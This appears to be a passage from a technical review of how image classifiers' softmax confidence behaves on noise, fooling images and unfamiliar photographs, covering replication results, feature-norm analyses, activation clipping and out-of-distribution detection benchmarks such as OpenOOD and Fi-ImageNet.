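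A recent replication suggests that AlexNet's low figure in 2014 was partly due to a short search. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) ran both of the original searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, first with the original settings and then for longer. They also ran their own search, which leaves most of the image black. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 target classes.

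| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like, original settings | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Noise-like, longer | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Patterned, original settings | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Patterned, longer | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Mostly black | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

For the noise-like images, the original search allowed about 8,000 trials per class and the longer search allowed 50,000. The extra trials raised AlexNet's median confidence from 25.89% to 99.91% with no change to the network. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that meaningless images rarely get high confidence. Finding some that do also doesn't show that they are common.

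ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with noise-like images and with mostly black images, which differed from a plain black picture in about 1% to 4% of their pixels. The proofs about ReLU networks do not cover ViT-B/16 because it uses layer normalisation. High confidence on meaningless images with valid pixels is therefore evidently not specific to ReLU networks, and layer normalisation does not prevent it.

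On ResNet-50, the mean confidence for the mostly black images was 79.53%, well below the median of 98.02%, so the search did poorly on a minority of classes that the median does not reflect. All three networks were at least five years old when Gupta and colleagues tested them, so this recent test does not cover the newest designs.

A second network can help detect some fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues took patterned images made for one ImageNet network and gave them to another that differed only in its random starting weights. The two networks assigned the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both had at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. This protection weakens when the search for fooling images can use all the networks. When the search targeted the average confidence of three networks with different designs, that average still exceeded 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

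### Smoothed, optimised and brightened noise

Hein and colleagues compared noise with real test pictures. They made half the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures and the other half by choosing pixel values at random. They then blurred each image, which turns fine static into soft blotches, and stretched its contrast to fill the valid range. The networks in the table below had standard training. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

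| Training data | Mean confidence, test pictures | Mean confidence, smoothed noise | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.943 | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.672 | 92.8% |

A confidence of 0.463 on noise is far above the 0.1 that a ten-class network would output if it gave every class the same probability. But confidence on MNIST digits is so much higher that it separates digits from noise almost perfectly. The CIFAR-100 network is less confident on noise, on average, than the CIFAR-10 network, but it separates noise from photographs less well because it is also less confident on photographs.

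For CIFAR-10, an AUROC of 0.827 means that confidence partly separates test pictures from noise, but a monitor set to accept 95% of test pictures would still accept about four in five noise images. For CIFAR-100 it would accept 92.8% of noise images, close to the 95% it would accept if confidence were uninformative.

Hein and colleagues then altered such noise images to raise the confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean confidence rose to 1.000 on all four datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.031 for MNIST, 0.035 for CIFAR-10, 0.004 for SVHN and 0.000 for CIFAR-100. FPR@95 was 100% in each case.

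An AUROC near 0 is worse for a monitor than 0.5, because it means that confidence ranks noise above real pictures. On CIFAR-10, the optimised noise scored higher than a real test picture in about 96.5% of pairs. A monitor that flips a coin would reject half of the noise, whereas a confidence monitor accepts all of it and rejects some real pictures. Rejecting the most confident inputs instead would make the monitor accept unoptimised noise more readily than real pictures, because that noise scores lower.

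Searching for noise that gets high confidence can change the result greatly. The MNIST network's AUROC was 0.998 on random smoothed noise, but 0.031 on altered versions of the same kind of noise that were selected for their high confidence.

Hein and colleagues also tried the construction from their theorem, multiplying unblurred static with values between 0 and 1 by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor for the standard networks was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. These factors are modest, but most of the scaled inputs are not valid images.

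Hein and colleagues brought the scaled images back into the allowed range by setting every pixel value above 1 to 1. Limiting pixel values did little to prevent high confidence in this test. Confidence still exceeded 95% for 98.7% of the images on MNIST and for at least 99.8% on the other three datasets.

These projected images are nearly white with darker specks, unlike ordinary static, because a factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values to the maximum and a factor of 28.1 pushes about 96%. The test requires very little searching, since only the brightness varies, and it succeeds from almost any starting static. It does not show that ordinary static gets high confidence, or whether a monitor could separate the projected images from real ones. On MNIST, where digits have a mean confidence of 0.991, a noise image at 0.96 might still rank below most digits, but on CIFAR-100, where photographs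 average 0.751, a noise image above 0.95 would outrank many photographs.

### Random samples of all valid images

If confidence were unrelated to how closely an image resembles the trained classes, the random patterns with the highest confidence would look no more like those classes than other random patterns do. To test this, Pearce and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a small convolutional ReLU network on them. They then drew 2²⁷ (about 134 million) patterns at random, all of them valid inputs, and looked at the five that the network classified most confidently as each digit.

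The 50 selected patterns were noisy but contained features that resembled their digits. This is the most direct evidence against the strong claim that confidence is unrelated to resemblance away from the training data. The network was not trained on random patterns, but its confidence in them seems to have depended partly on how much they looked like digits.

The sample of 134 million patterns covered only about one in 18 quadrillion of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns. It is still large enough to estimate the share of any reasonably common kind of pattern, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its size. But the sample is not enough to determine what the rarest patterns look like, including those with the highest confidence. A search might find patterns that score higher than all 50 and don't look like anything recognizable.

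The sample also almost certainly contained no real digits. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, and the chance that even one of their shrunken versions appeared among the random patterns is about 3 in a trillion. The experiment therefore compared noise only with other noise, whereas a monitor has to score real digits higher than noise. A network could rank random patterns by their resemblance to digits and still give the highest-ranked ones a confidence of 0.9999.

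The result also relies on people judging 50 patterns by eye while knowing which digit to look for. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people can often see why a network chose a label once they know the label. A stronger test would mix the highest-confidence patterns with lower-confidence ones and ask viewers to guess the digits without seeing the labels. It would also use larger images, since a 9 by 9 pattern needs only a few well-placed pixels to suggest a stroke.

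*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) sorts white noise images by the class an MNIST network assigns them, then averages the images in each class. For a convolutional network, the averages started to look like the corresponding digits after about 10,000 samples. For a simple fully connected network and a recurrent network they did not, though they still carried enough information to help predict the class of real digits. The labels these networks assign to noise are therefore not arbitrary. However, the averages depend only on which class scores highest, and a network can choose the most similar digit while being far too confident in it.

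Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, come closest to measuring how often a classifier makes confident but meaningless predictions across all valid images. They studied networks that distinguish only the digits 0 and 1 and output a single logit, strongly negative for 0 and strongly positive for 1. For images of 5 by 5 black or white pixels, they ran a network with 99.7% test accuracy on all 2²⁵ possible inputs, about 34 million. The outputs spread widely but centred on a logit of about −5, or 0.993 confidence that the image is a 0.

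There are too many possible full-size MNIST images to list, so Liu and colleagues estimated the distribution of logits with a sampling method that had closely matched the full count on the small images. For a convolutional network with 97.8% test accuracy, most valid images had logits around −55, while real test digits ranged from about −20 to 12. At −55, the confidence differs from 1 only in the 24th decimal place. A typical image of random static therefore gets a higher confidence than any test digit, even though nobody has optimised it to do so. This implies an AUROC close to 0 if the computer does not round the values.

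The estimate is less reliable for rare images. By this estimate, images with a logit of 18 are rarer than typical ones by a factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰, but only about e⁴³⁴⁷ valid images exist. The peak near −55 is better supported, because a simpler sampler that changed pixels at random stayed at logits between about −55 and −53 for 60 million steps.

Liu and colleagues also inspected hundreds of images from different parts of the logit range and found no recognisable digits, even in images whose logits matched those of real digits. Images with higher logits tended to have darker backgrounds, so the network may have relied on background brightness to tell a 1 from a 0. The researchers warn that their findings are specific to the networks they trained. For a ResNet-18 with 100% test accuracy, random images had logits from about −220 to −33, but the sampling had not converged, so they drew no conclusions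 about the share of images at each logit value.

These findings are compatible with those of Pearce and colleagues, who looked for features reminiscent of a digit, while Liu and colleagues looked for a recognisable digit. A noise pattern can have a stroke in the right place, or just the right background, without being a digit. The two studies also used different networks, and a ten-class network needs more features than one that only separates 0 from 1. Nearly all images drawn evenly from the space of valid pixel values are static, so even an exact count over this space would mainly predict how a monitor handles a faulty sensor, not a photograph of an unknown object.

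## Measurements inside networks shown unfamiliar images

Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any image drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 1. Yet confidence tends to be lower on most collections of unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones. To find out why, researchers have compared the penultimate features, the activations of the last hidden layer, on both kinds of image. In many networks, these features are weaker on unfamiliar images, which brings the logits closer together. In other networks, some features are unusually strong on unfamiliar images, which can raise confidence.

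### Feature length and angle

The penultimate features of an image form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The final-layer weights of each class form another arrow with the same number of entries. Leaving aside the constant that the final layer adds for each class, Pearce and colleagues write each logit as

logit of class k = feature length × weight length of class k × cos θₖ,

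where θₖ is the angle between the two arrows. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Feature length multiplies every logit, so halving it has the same effect as temperature scaling with T = 2. Pearce and colleagues prove that shortening a feature vector without changing its direction lowers confidence for any arrangement of the class weights.

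Suppose the weights for cat, dog and truck all have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart in a plane. The table shows what happens when the features get shorter or turn from the cat weights towards the dog weights.

| Feature length | Angle from cat weights | Cat, dog and truck logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0° | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0° | 2, −1, −1 | 0.909 |
| 4 | 30° | 3.46, 0, −3.46 | 0.969 |
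| 2 | 30° | 1.73, 0, −1.73 | 0.828 |

Pearce and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to cause both changes. A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum over a small patch, and its output is largest when the patch matches the pattern of its weights. Training makes the filters respond to features that distinguish the trained classes. An unfamiliar image contains few of these features, so the activations are weak. Those it does contain rarely occur in the combinations seen in training, so the activation vector points between the classes' weight vectors.

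In ResNet-18 networks trained on standard image collections, both the feature length and the largest cosine tended to be lower on images from other collections. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) suggests one reason. The usual training score rewards long features on training images because they raise the probability of the correct class, but nothing in training directly lengthens the features of other images.

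The logits show the same pattern. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images tend to produce a lower top logit and higher remaining logits. Likewise, from the first row of the table to the second, the cat logit falls from 4 to 2 and the other two logits rise from −2 to −1.

Shorter features do not always bring confidence below a monitor's threshold. If familiar images had a feature length of 20 in this example, an unfamiliar image with half that length would still have a confidence of 0.9999994. The familiar image's confidence would be higher, but a threshold of 0.99 would accept both.

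### Class weights that spread evenly

Turning the features away from the nearest class weights lowers confidence only for some arrangements of the weights. Pearce and colleagues give a counterexample with three classes, whose weights are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The features (1, 0) point along the third class's weights and give a confidence of 0.665. The features (0.9, −0.44) have almost the same length but point about 26 degrees away, and they give a higher confidence of 0.700. Confidence rises because the turn lowers the first class's logit and no class has weights in the direction the features turned towards.

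This cannot happen with three classes if their weights have equal lengths and are evenly spread. With K evenly spread classes, the cosine of the angle between any two classes' weights is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes. Pearce and colleagues prove that, with this arrangement, turning away always lowers confidence for two or three classes, and they give an approximate argument for large numbers of classes. They also prove that the arrangement minimises the training score in an idealised setting with equally common classes. The networks they measured came fairly close to it, although related classes such as dog breeds had weights pointing partly in the same direction.

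One experiment tested whether the arrangement of final-layer weights matters in practice. It used a small convolutional network trained on three MNIST digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. The final-layer weights were fixed in various arrangements while the remaining layers were trained. One poor arrangement was the "sandwich" in the counterexample, where two classes have opposite weights and the third lies between them. Every version classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only the networks with evenly spread or freely trained final-layer weights had a high AUROC.

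Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and differ greatly in how well their confidence detects unfamiliar images. Because Pearce and colleagues set the class weights deliberately, the experiment is evidence that the weights cause this difference, but it covers only one easy task with three classes. In a separate test on MNIST and clothing pictures, they found that adding layers kept improving detection after accuracy had levelled off. They suggest that deeper layers respond to larger and more complete parts of an object, which unfamiliar images are less likely to contain.

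### Drift towards the best constant answer

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments mentioned earlier, in which unfamiliar inputs moved predictions towards the best constant answer. This is the best answer a network can give without using its input. For a classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to that class's share of the training data.

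To measure how unfamiliar a collection of test pictures is, they passed the training and test pictures through a separate pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on its features to tell the two collections apart. For each test picture, this classifier estimates the probability that it came from the test collection, and the score is the average of these probabilities. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the collections, and 1 means that it distinguishes them perfectly. A high score does not necessarily mean that the test pictures are difficult. A test collection containing only one distinctive type of training picture would score high, even if the network being tested handled such pictures well.

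For classifiers, they measured the distance to the constant answer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With ten equally common classes, a prediction that gives one class a probability of 1 is 2.30 away from the constant answer, while a prediction that gives one class 0.5 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine is 0.51 away.

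Across eight datasets, the average distance to the constant answer fell as the score rose. The shifts included noise and blur, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by other users. The trend also held for networks that predict a number and its uncertainty. Their predicted uncertainty grew on less familiar inputs, so the networks were not just shrinking all their outputs.

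Most of these inputs still belonged to the trained classes, so the trend shows that confidence responds to unfamiliarity, including in drawing style, and not only to the absence of a trained class. The trend is an average over whole collections, so individual images can still get high confidence.

### Weak signals and constant terms

Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At each layer, they compared the size of the weighted sums, before adding the layer's constants, with the size on training data. In the later layers, the sums shrank as the researchers rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs.

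The cause appears to be a mismatch between the activations and the next layer's weights. Suppose a layer responds only to the direction (0.6, 0.8). The inputs (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, but the first produces an output of 5 and the second produces 0. Real layers respond to more than one direction, so they usually pass on part of an unfamiliar signal. If each of five layers passed on half, about 3% would remain. Kang and colleagues found that less of the activation on shifted images lay in the directions the next layer responds to most strongly.

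When little signal remains, the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the constants that each layer adds. To see what the biases produce alone, Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero and computed the output. It closely matched the best constant answer. They found similar trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

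The theory of Kang and colleagues covers the much simpler case of ReLU networks with two classes and a single output, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on inputs of limited length. If such a network fits enough training data, its features on new inputs of a familiar kind must be large on average. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each layer's weights also respond almost entirely to a single direction. The output on unfamiliar inputs is therefore small if, at any layer, their features have little component in that direction. The theory doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs have such features. Kang and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis supported by their measurements.

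For a network with one constant in its final layer, they show that the constant depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This constant approximates the best constant answer if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

They also report exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to cause errors, the predictions moved further from the constant answer than on ordinary digits, and activations grew throughout the network. The alterations may have aligned the activations more closely with the weights. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces followed the trend when they blurred the pictures, but not when they added impulse noise, which drastically changes scattered pixels but is not designed to cause errors. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture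 as wrinkles.

### Unusually large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) report a different pattern in *ReAct*. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and averaged each feature in its penultimate layer over ImageNet images and over iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of wild species. The averages were nearly the same for all features on ImageNet but varied widely on iNaturalist, with sharp peaks at a few features. Three other image collections and Gaussian noise gave patterns similar to iNaturalist's.

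Some of this unevenness may come from the averaging. ImageNet has 1,000 classes that activate different features, so their peaks even out in the average. A narrower collection activates the same few features repeatedly, and the average activations for a single ImageNet class might be just as uneven.

Clipping provides stronger evidence that large activations matter. Sun and colleagues replaced every penultimate-layer activation above a cut-off with the cut-off itself, then computed the energy score, which is the logarithm of softmax's denominator. The table gives averages over the four collections of unfamiliar images.

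| Share of familiar activations below the cut-off | Cut-off | FPR@95, energy score | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | – | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99% | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95% | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65% | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

A cut-off that clipped only the largest 1% of activations from familiar images reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 58.4% to 44.6%, with no loss of accuracy. A small number of very large activations had therefore been giving many unfamiliar images high scores. Lower cut-offs eventually removed useful information too, and at 0.50 detection was worse than without clipping.

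Clipping had a smaller effect on confidence than on the energy score. Clipping activations at the 90th percentile lowered FPR@95 for confidence from 67.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet and from 56.7% to 53.8% on CIFAR-10. Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so a large activation that raises many logits together affects it less. A confidence monitor still accepted most of the unfamiliar images it had accepted before clipping, so large activations account for only part of the problem.

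In *TSRE*, Gao, He and colleagues (2025) also treat extremely high activations as a cause of overconfidence, but object to using one cut-off for every feature. They found that activations follow skewed distributions that differ between features, so a value that is extreme for one feature may be ordinary for another.

### When features shrink and when they grow

Unfamiliar images can have weaker features on average but larger peaks. For example, if a familiar image activates nine features at 1 each, their mean is 1 and the feature vector has length 3. An unfamiliar image that activates one feature at 4 and the other eight at 0 has a lower mean, 0.44, but a greater length, 4. Clipping each feature at 1.5 would reduce the unfamiliar image's length to 1.5 and leave the familiar image's features unchanged.

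*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found distributions of this kind in a ResNet-50. The network's activations on ImageNet resembled the positive half of a normal distribution, while those on unfamiliar collections resembled the positive half of a Laplace distribution, which has more values near zero and more very large ones. If the full distributions have equal spread, a value more than four standard deviations from the centre is about 55 times as likely under the Laplace distribution. The paper also gives examples of other networks where both groups look roughly normal.

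Recent measurements differ on which way the features change. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) measured the activations that a network averages over image positions to produce each penultimate feature. For most features, the mean, maximum and spread of these activations were lower on unfamiliar images. In a ResNet-18, the difference between CIFAR-10 photographs and textures was larger for the maximum than for the mean.

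Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that, in a range of publicly available ImageNet networks, photographs from NINCO, a collection of classes absent from ImageNet, tended to have longer features than ImageNet photographs. Noise and single-colour images often had short ones. They argue that earlier findings of shorter features for unfamiliar images came mostly from simple networks trained for unusually long. Feature length also varies strongly between and within the trained classes. In the transformer SwinV2-B, it varied much more than a normal distribution would predict, so length alone is a poor guide to whether an image is familiar.

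Confidence was still partly useful in these networks. Its FPR@95 averaged 52.7% across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested on five unfamiliar collections. An uninformative score would give 95%. Confidence depends on both the length and the angle of the features, and those of unfamiliar photographs may be longer but point less clearly towards one class.

Hassan and colleagues' results also suggest that the role of large activations depends heavily on the network. In Swin-B, another transformer, clipping raised the energy score's average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.85. In ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the energy score's AUROC was 0.87 and clipping barely changed it. One score that rescales the features had an AUROC of 0.29 in Swin-B, which means it usually ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Confidence had a higher AUROC than the unclipped energy score in Swin-B, at 0.82,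 but a lower one in ConvNeXt-B, at 0.74.

Noise does not always produce weak features either. In the digit network that Liu and colleagues studied, typical static produced a more extreme logit than any test digit did. Engineers therefore cannot assume that features will shrink on unfamiliar images, and have to measure them in the network they plan to deploy.

### Scaling an image and replacing its content

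The drift towards the constant answer and the theorem by Hein and colleagues involve different changes to the input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles the length of the features and leaves their direction unchanged, so confidence rises. In a network with bias terms, the direction can change at first, but once the input has been scaled up enough to enter its last activation region, the features approach a fixed direction or stop changing. Under the theorem's condition on the slopes, the features keep getting longer.

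Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a frog changes the direction. The length may fall because many cat features are missing, or rise because a few features respond strongly. Pixel values stay within their valid range, so the theorem does not predict whether confidence will be higher for the frog or the cat.

Pearce and colleagues argue that plots of networks with two inputs have misled people about this. Such a network has little to extract, so its features are simple transformations of the coordinates. The obvious way to create an unfamiliar input for it is to move outwards, whereas an image can become unfamiliar through a change in what it shows. These plots are therefore a poor guide to photographs, but it does not follow that new content will lower confidence.

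### Reading a confidence value

Low confidence may mean that the features the network learned are weak or missing in the image, or that the image combines features of several classes. It can also occur on an ordinary but ambiguous image. Rejecting all low-confidence images can help an engineer avoid wrong labels, but a rejection does not show that the image is unfamiliar.

High confidence means that the features strongly favour one class over the others. An image can meet this condition without closely resembling the class, because a few strong features can be enough. In the experiment by Pearce and colleagues, the random black-and-white patterns that received the highest confidence had strokes reminiscent of digits but were still noise. In another of their examples, a network trained on three classes of clothing consistently labelled handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence.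 The digits produced nearly the same penultimate-layer features as the boots, which is called feature overlap, so no monitor that uses only those features could reliably separate them.

The constant answer can be confident if some classes are much more common than others. Suppose 95% of the scans used to train a two-class medical classifier show healthy tissue and 5% show a tumour. The best constant answer is "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95. If a faulty machine produces a scan that activates no learned features, the classifier could give this answer, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would accept it.

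Imbalance can also make confidence rise as the features weaken. To produce the constant answer, the final layer's constants must favour "healthy" by a logit gap of 2.94. If the features of a scan favour "tumour" by 6, the classifier outputs "tumour" with a confidence of 0.96. Confidence falls to 0.51 when the features are half as long, but when they shrink to zero, the classifier outputs "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95. The monitor would therefore flag the scan with half-length features but accept the one with no features.

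## Benchmarks on real images from unknown classes

Weaker features and unusual angles can lower a classifier's confidence on an unfamiliar picture. The drop helps a monitor only if confidence falls below its level on ordinary pictures. Researchers use benchmarks of real photographs to measure how often this happens.

### The standard design

To run a benchmark, researchers take a classifier trained on one image collection and record its confidence on test images from that collection and on images from another collection whose classes were not in its training data. AUROC and FPR@95 measure how well confidence separates the two groups.

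Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced this design in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with reusing existing image collections, at a time when similar tests often relied on private or low-quality data. Some of their results were:

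| Training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Mean confidence on unfamiliar pictures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten characters | 86% | 0.96 |
| MNIST | characters in printed typefaces | 92% | 0.85 |
| MNIST | black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs | 87% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |

The digit classifier's mean confidence was 87% on photographs of animals and vehicles, but it was usually even more confident on digits, so the AUROC was 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the probability is misleading on its own but useful when compared with the probabilities for familiar pictures. An engineer who picks a threshold of 0.8 because it seems high would probably accept many of the photographs.

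These scores are probably somewhat higher than a deployed monitor would achieve, because the familiar group seems to have contained only correctly classified pictures. Misclassified pictures tend to have low confidence, so removing them raises the AUROC. The paper describes the group in two ways, but the proportions of familiar pictures suggest that misclassified ones were removed. Familiar pictures made up 49% of the mixture with noise for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, and removing misclassified pictures would leave a smaller share for CIFAR-100 because its network was less accurate.

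A detector with a high AUROC can also accept many unfamiliar pictures. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported a headline comparison in which the confidence baseline accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar pictures when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones (FPR@95).

### Near and far classes on ImageNet

Most recent work uses ImageNet as the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, divides the unfamiliar collections into near ones, which resemble the training data in some way, and far ones, which differ more. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), the near group in the ImageNet version consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected pictures. The far group consists of iNaturalist, OpenImage-O (a set of general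 photographs) and a texture collection.

The following five scores are for the confidence of a publicly available ResNet-50. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists all five, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives the same values for the far collections.

| Collection | Group | AUROC | FPR@95 |
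|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 0.721 | 74.5% |
| NINCO | near | 0.800 | 56.9% |
| iNaturalist | far | 0.884 | 43.3% |
| Textures | far | 0.824 | 60.9% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 0.849 | 50.1% |

The average AUROC is 0.760 on the near collections and 0.852 on the far ones. Confidence is clearly better than guessing on all five collections, but a monitor that accepts 95% of ImageNet pictures also accepts, on average, 65.7% of the near pictures and 51.4% of the far ones (the FPR@95). The grouping is only a rough guide to difficulty, since the monitor accepts a larger share of the textures, which are far, than of the NINCO pictures, which are near.

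On SSB-hard, more elaborate scores accepted even more unknown pictures than confidence did. The energy score accepted 76.5%, and clipping large activations accepted 77.6%. Confidence is therefore not the only score that performs poorly on classes that closely resemble the trained ones.

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, including ResNets, transformers and ConvNeXt V2 networks. The unfamiliar images came from textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Using confidence, the networks accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average. Using the largest logit, the energy score or entropy, they also accepted more than 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, the acceptance rate using confidence was 83.2% for a ResNet-18 and 56.2% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

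Studies can report very different scores for the same network architecture on a dataset of the same name. Li and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 accepted 70.3% of iNaturalist images, compared with 43.3% in the table above. The trained weights or the selection of images may differ, so one published figure is a poor estimate of how another ResNet-50 will perform.

### Unknown objects inside ImageNet

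Some test sets meant to contain only unknown classes include objects that ImageNet covers. When a monitor correctly accepts an image of such an object, the result counts as a false positive and raises the monitor's FPR@95. These test sets can also differ from ImageNet in how their images were collected, and a score may respond to that difference instead of the unknown class.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by looking for unknown objects inside ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had reviewed all 50,000 pictures and left 2,597 without a definite ImageNet class. Annotators compared these with similar ImageNet classes, using image searches and descriptions from a language model, and kept 655 that clearly showed something else. One showed a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

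Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks with 21 scores each, including confidence. Even the best score for each network accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the 655 pictures, so confidence accepted at least as many. With one network, EVA02-L, the best score accepted 65.0% of them but only 16.9% of NINCO. The sample is small, but they calculate a margin of error of less than 4 percentage points, far smaller than this gap.

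These 655 pictures are harder to identify as unknown than pictures of typical unknown objects. They entered ImageNet because people mistook them for one of its classes, and more than half show something closely related to their original label, such as a different breed or a near-identical instrument. The scores on them are relevant to an operator who expects lookalikes but too pessimistic for one who expects random objects.

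### What acceptance tells an operator

Suppose a monitor has an FPR@95 of 60%, a little better than the average for confidence in the tests by Li and colleagues. It accepts 95% of familiar pictures and 60% of unknown ones. The likelihood ratio of acceptance is therefore 0.95/0.60, which means the monitor is about 1.6 times as likely to accept a familiar picture as an unknown one.

If 1% of incoming pictures are unknown, 10,000 pictures include 100 unknown and 9,900 familiar ones. The monitor accepts 60 of the unknown pictures and 9,405 of the familiar ones, so about 0.6% of accepted pictures are unknown, down from 1% of incoming pictures. The assumed 1% is realistic for at least one collection, since 655 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, or 1.3%, are unknown.

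The same calculation for other values of FPR@95, again with 1% unknown pictures, gives:

| FPR@95 | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Unknown share among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 43.3% (ResNet-50, iNaturalist) | 2.2 | 0.46% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.63% |
| 74.5% (ResNet-50, SSB-hard) | 1.3 | 0.79% |
| 95% (uninformative) | 1.0 | 1.00% |

A rejection is more informative than an acceptance. With an FPR@95 of 60%, the monitor rejects 40% of unknown pictures and 5% of familiar ones, so it is eight times as likely to reject an unknown picture. It rejects 535 of the 10,000 pictures, and 40 of those are unknown. Unknown pictures therefore make up about 7.5% of the rejected pictures, compared with 1% of all pictures. A rejection is a reasonable prompt for a closer look, while an acceptance gives the operator little new reason to believe that the picture belongs to a known class.

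### Pearce and colleagues' attribution of errors

To find out why confidence misses unfamiliar pictures, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on one of five collections and used the other four as unfamiliar pictures. They mostly used softmax entropy, whose mean AUROC (88.4%) was slightly higher than that of the largest probability (87.7%).

They replaced entropy with two other scores in turn and attributed any improvement to fixing the problem that the new score addresses. The first score was entropy computed after dividing the logits by 10, which prevents rounding from giving many pictures the same score. This made no difference in these networks.

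The second score ignores softmax and measures how common a picture's penultimate-layer features are in the training data. It models the training features as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, with as many clusters as classes, and computes the mixture's density at the new picture's features. The density is low for features far from every cluster, even if softmax confidence is high, and can be high for a familiar picture between two classes, even if softmax confidence is low. Pearce and colleagues therefore attributed the gain from this score to both softmax's high confidence outside the training clusters, which they call extrapolation, and its low confidence on ambiguous familiar classes.

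Finally, they attributed the remaining error to feature overlap.

| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation or ambiguous classes | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
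| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table gives CIFAR-10's overlap as 0.7, but it should be 10.7, which is the difference between 100% and the density AUROC of 89.3% and the only value consistent with the published mean of 7.4. The caption also names rounding as the main cause of failure, although the table shows no failures due to rounding in these networks.

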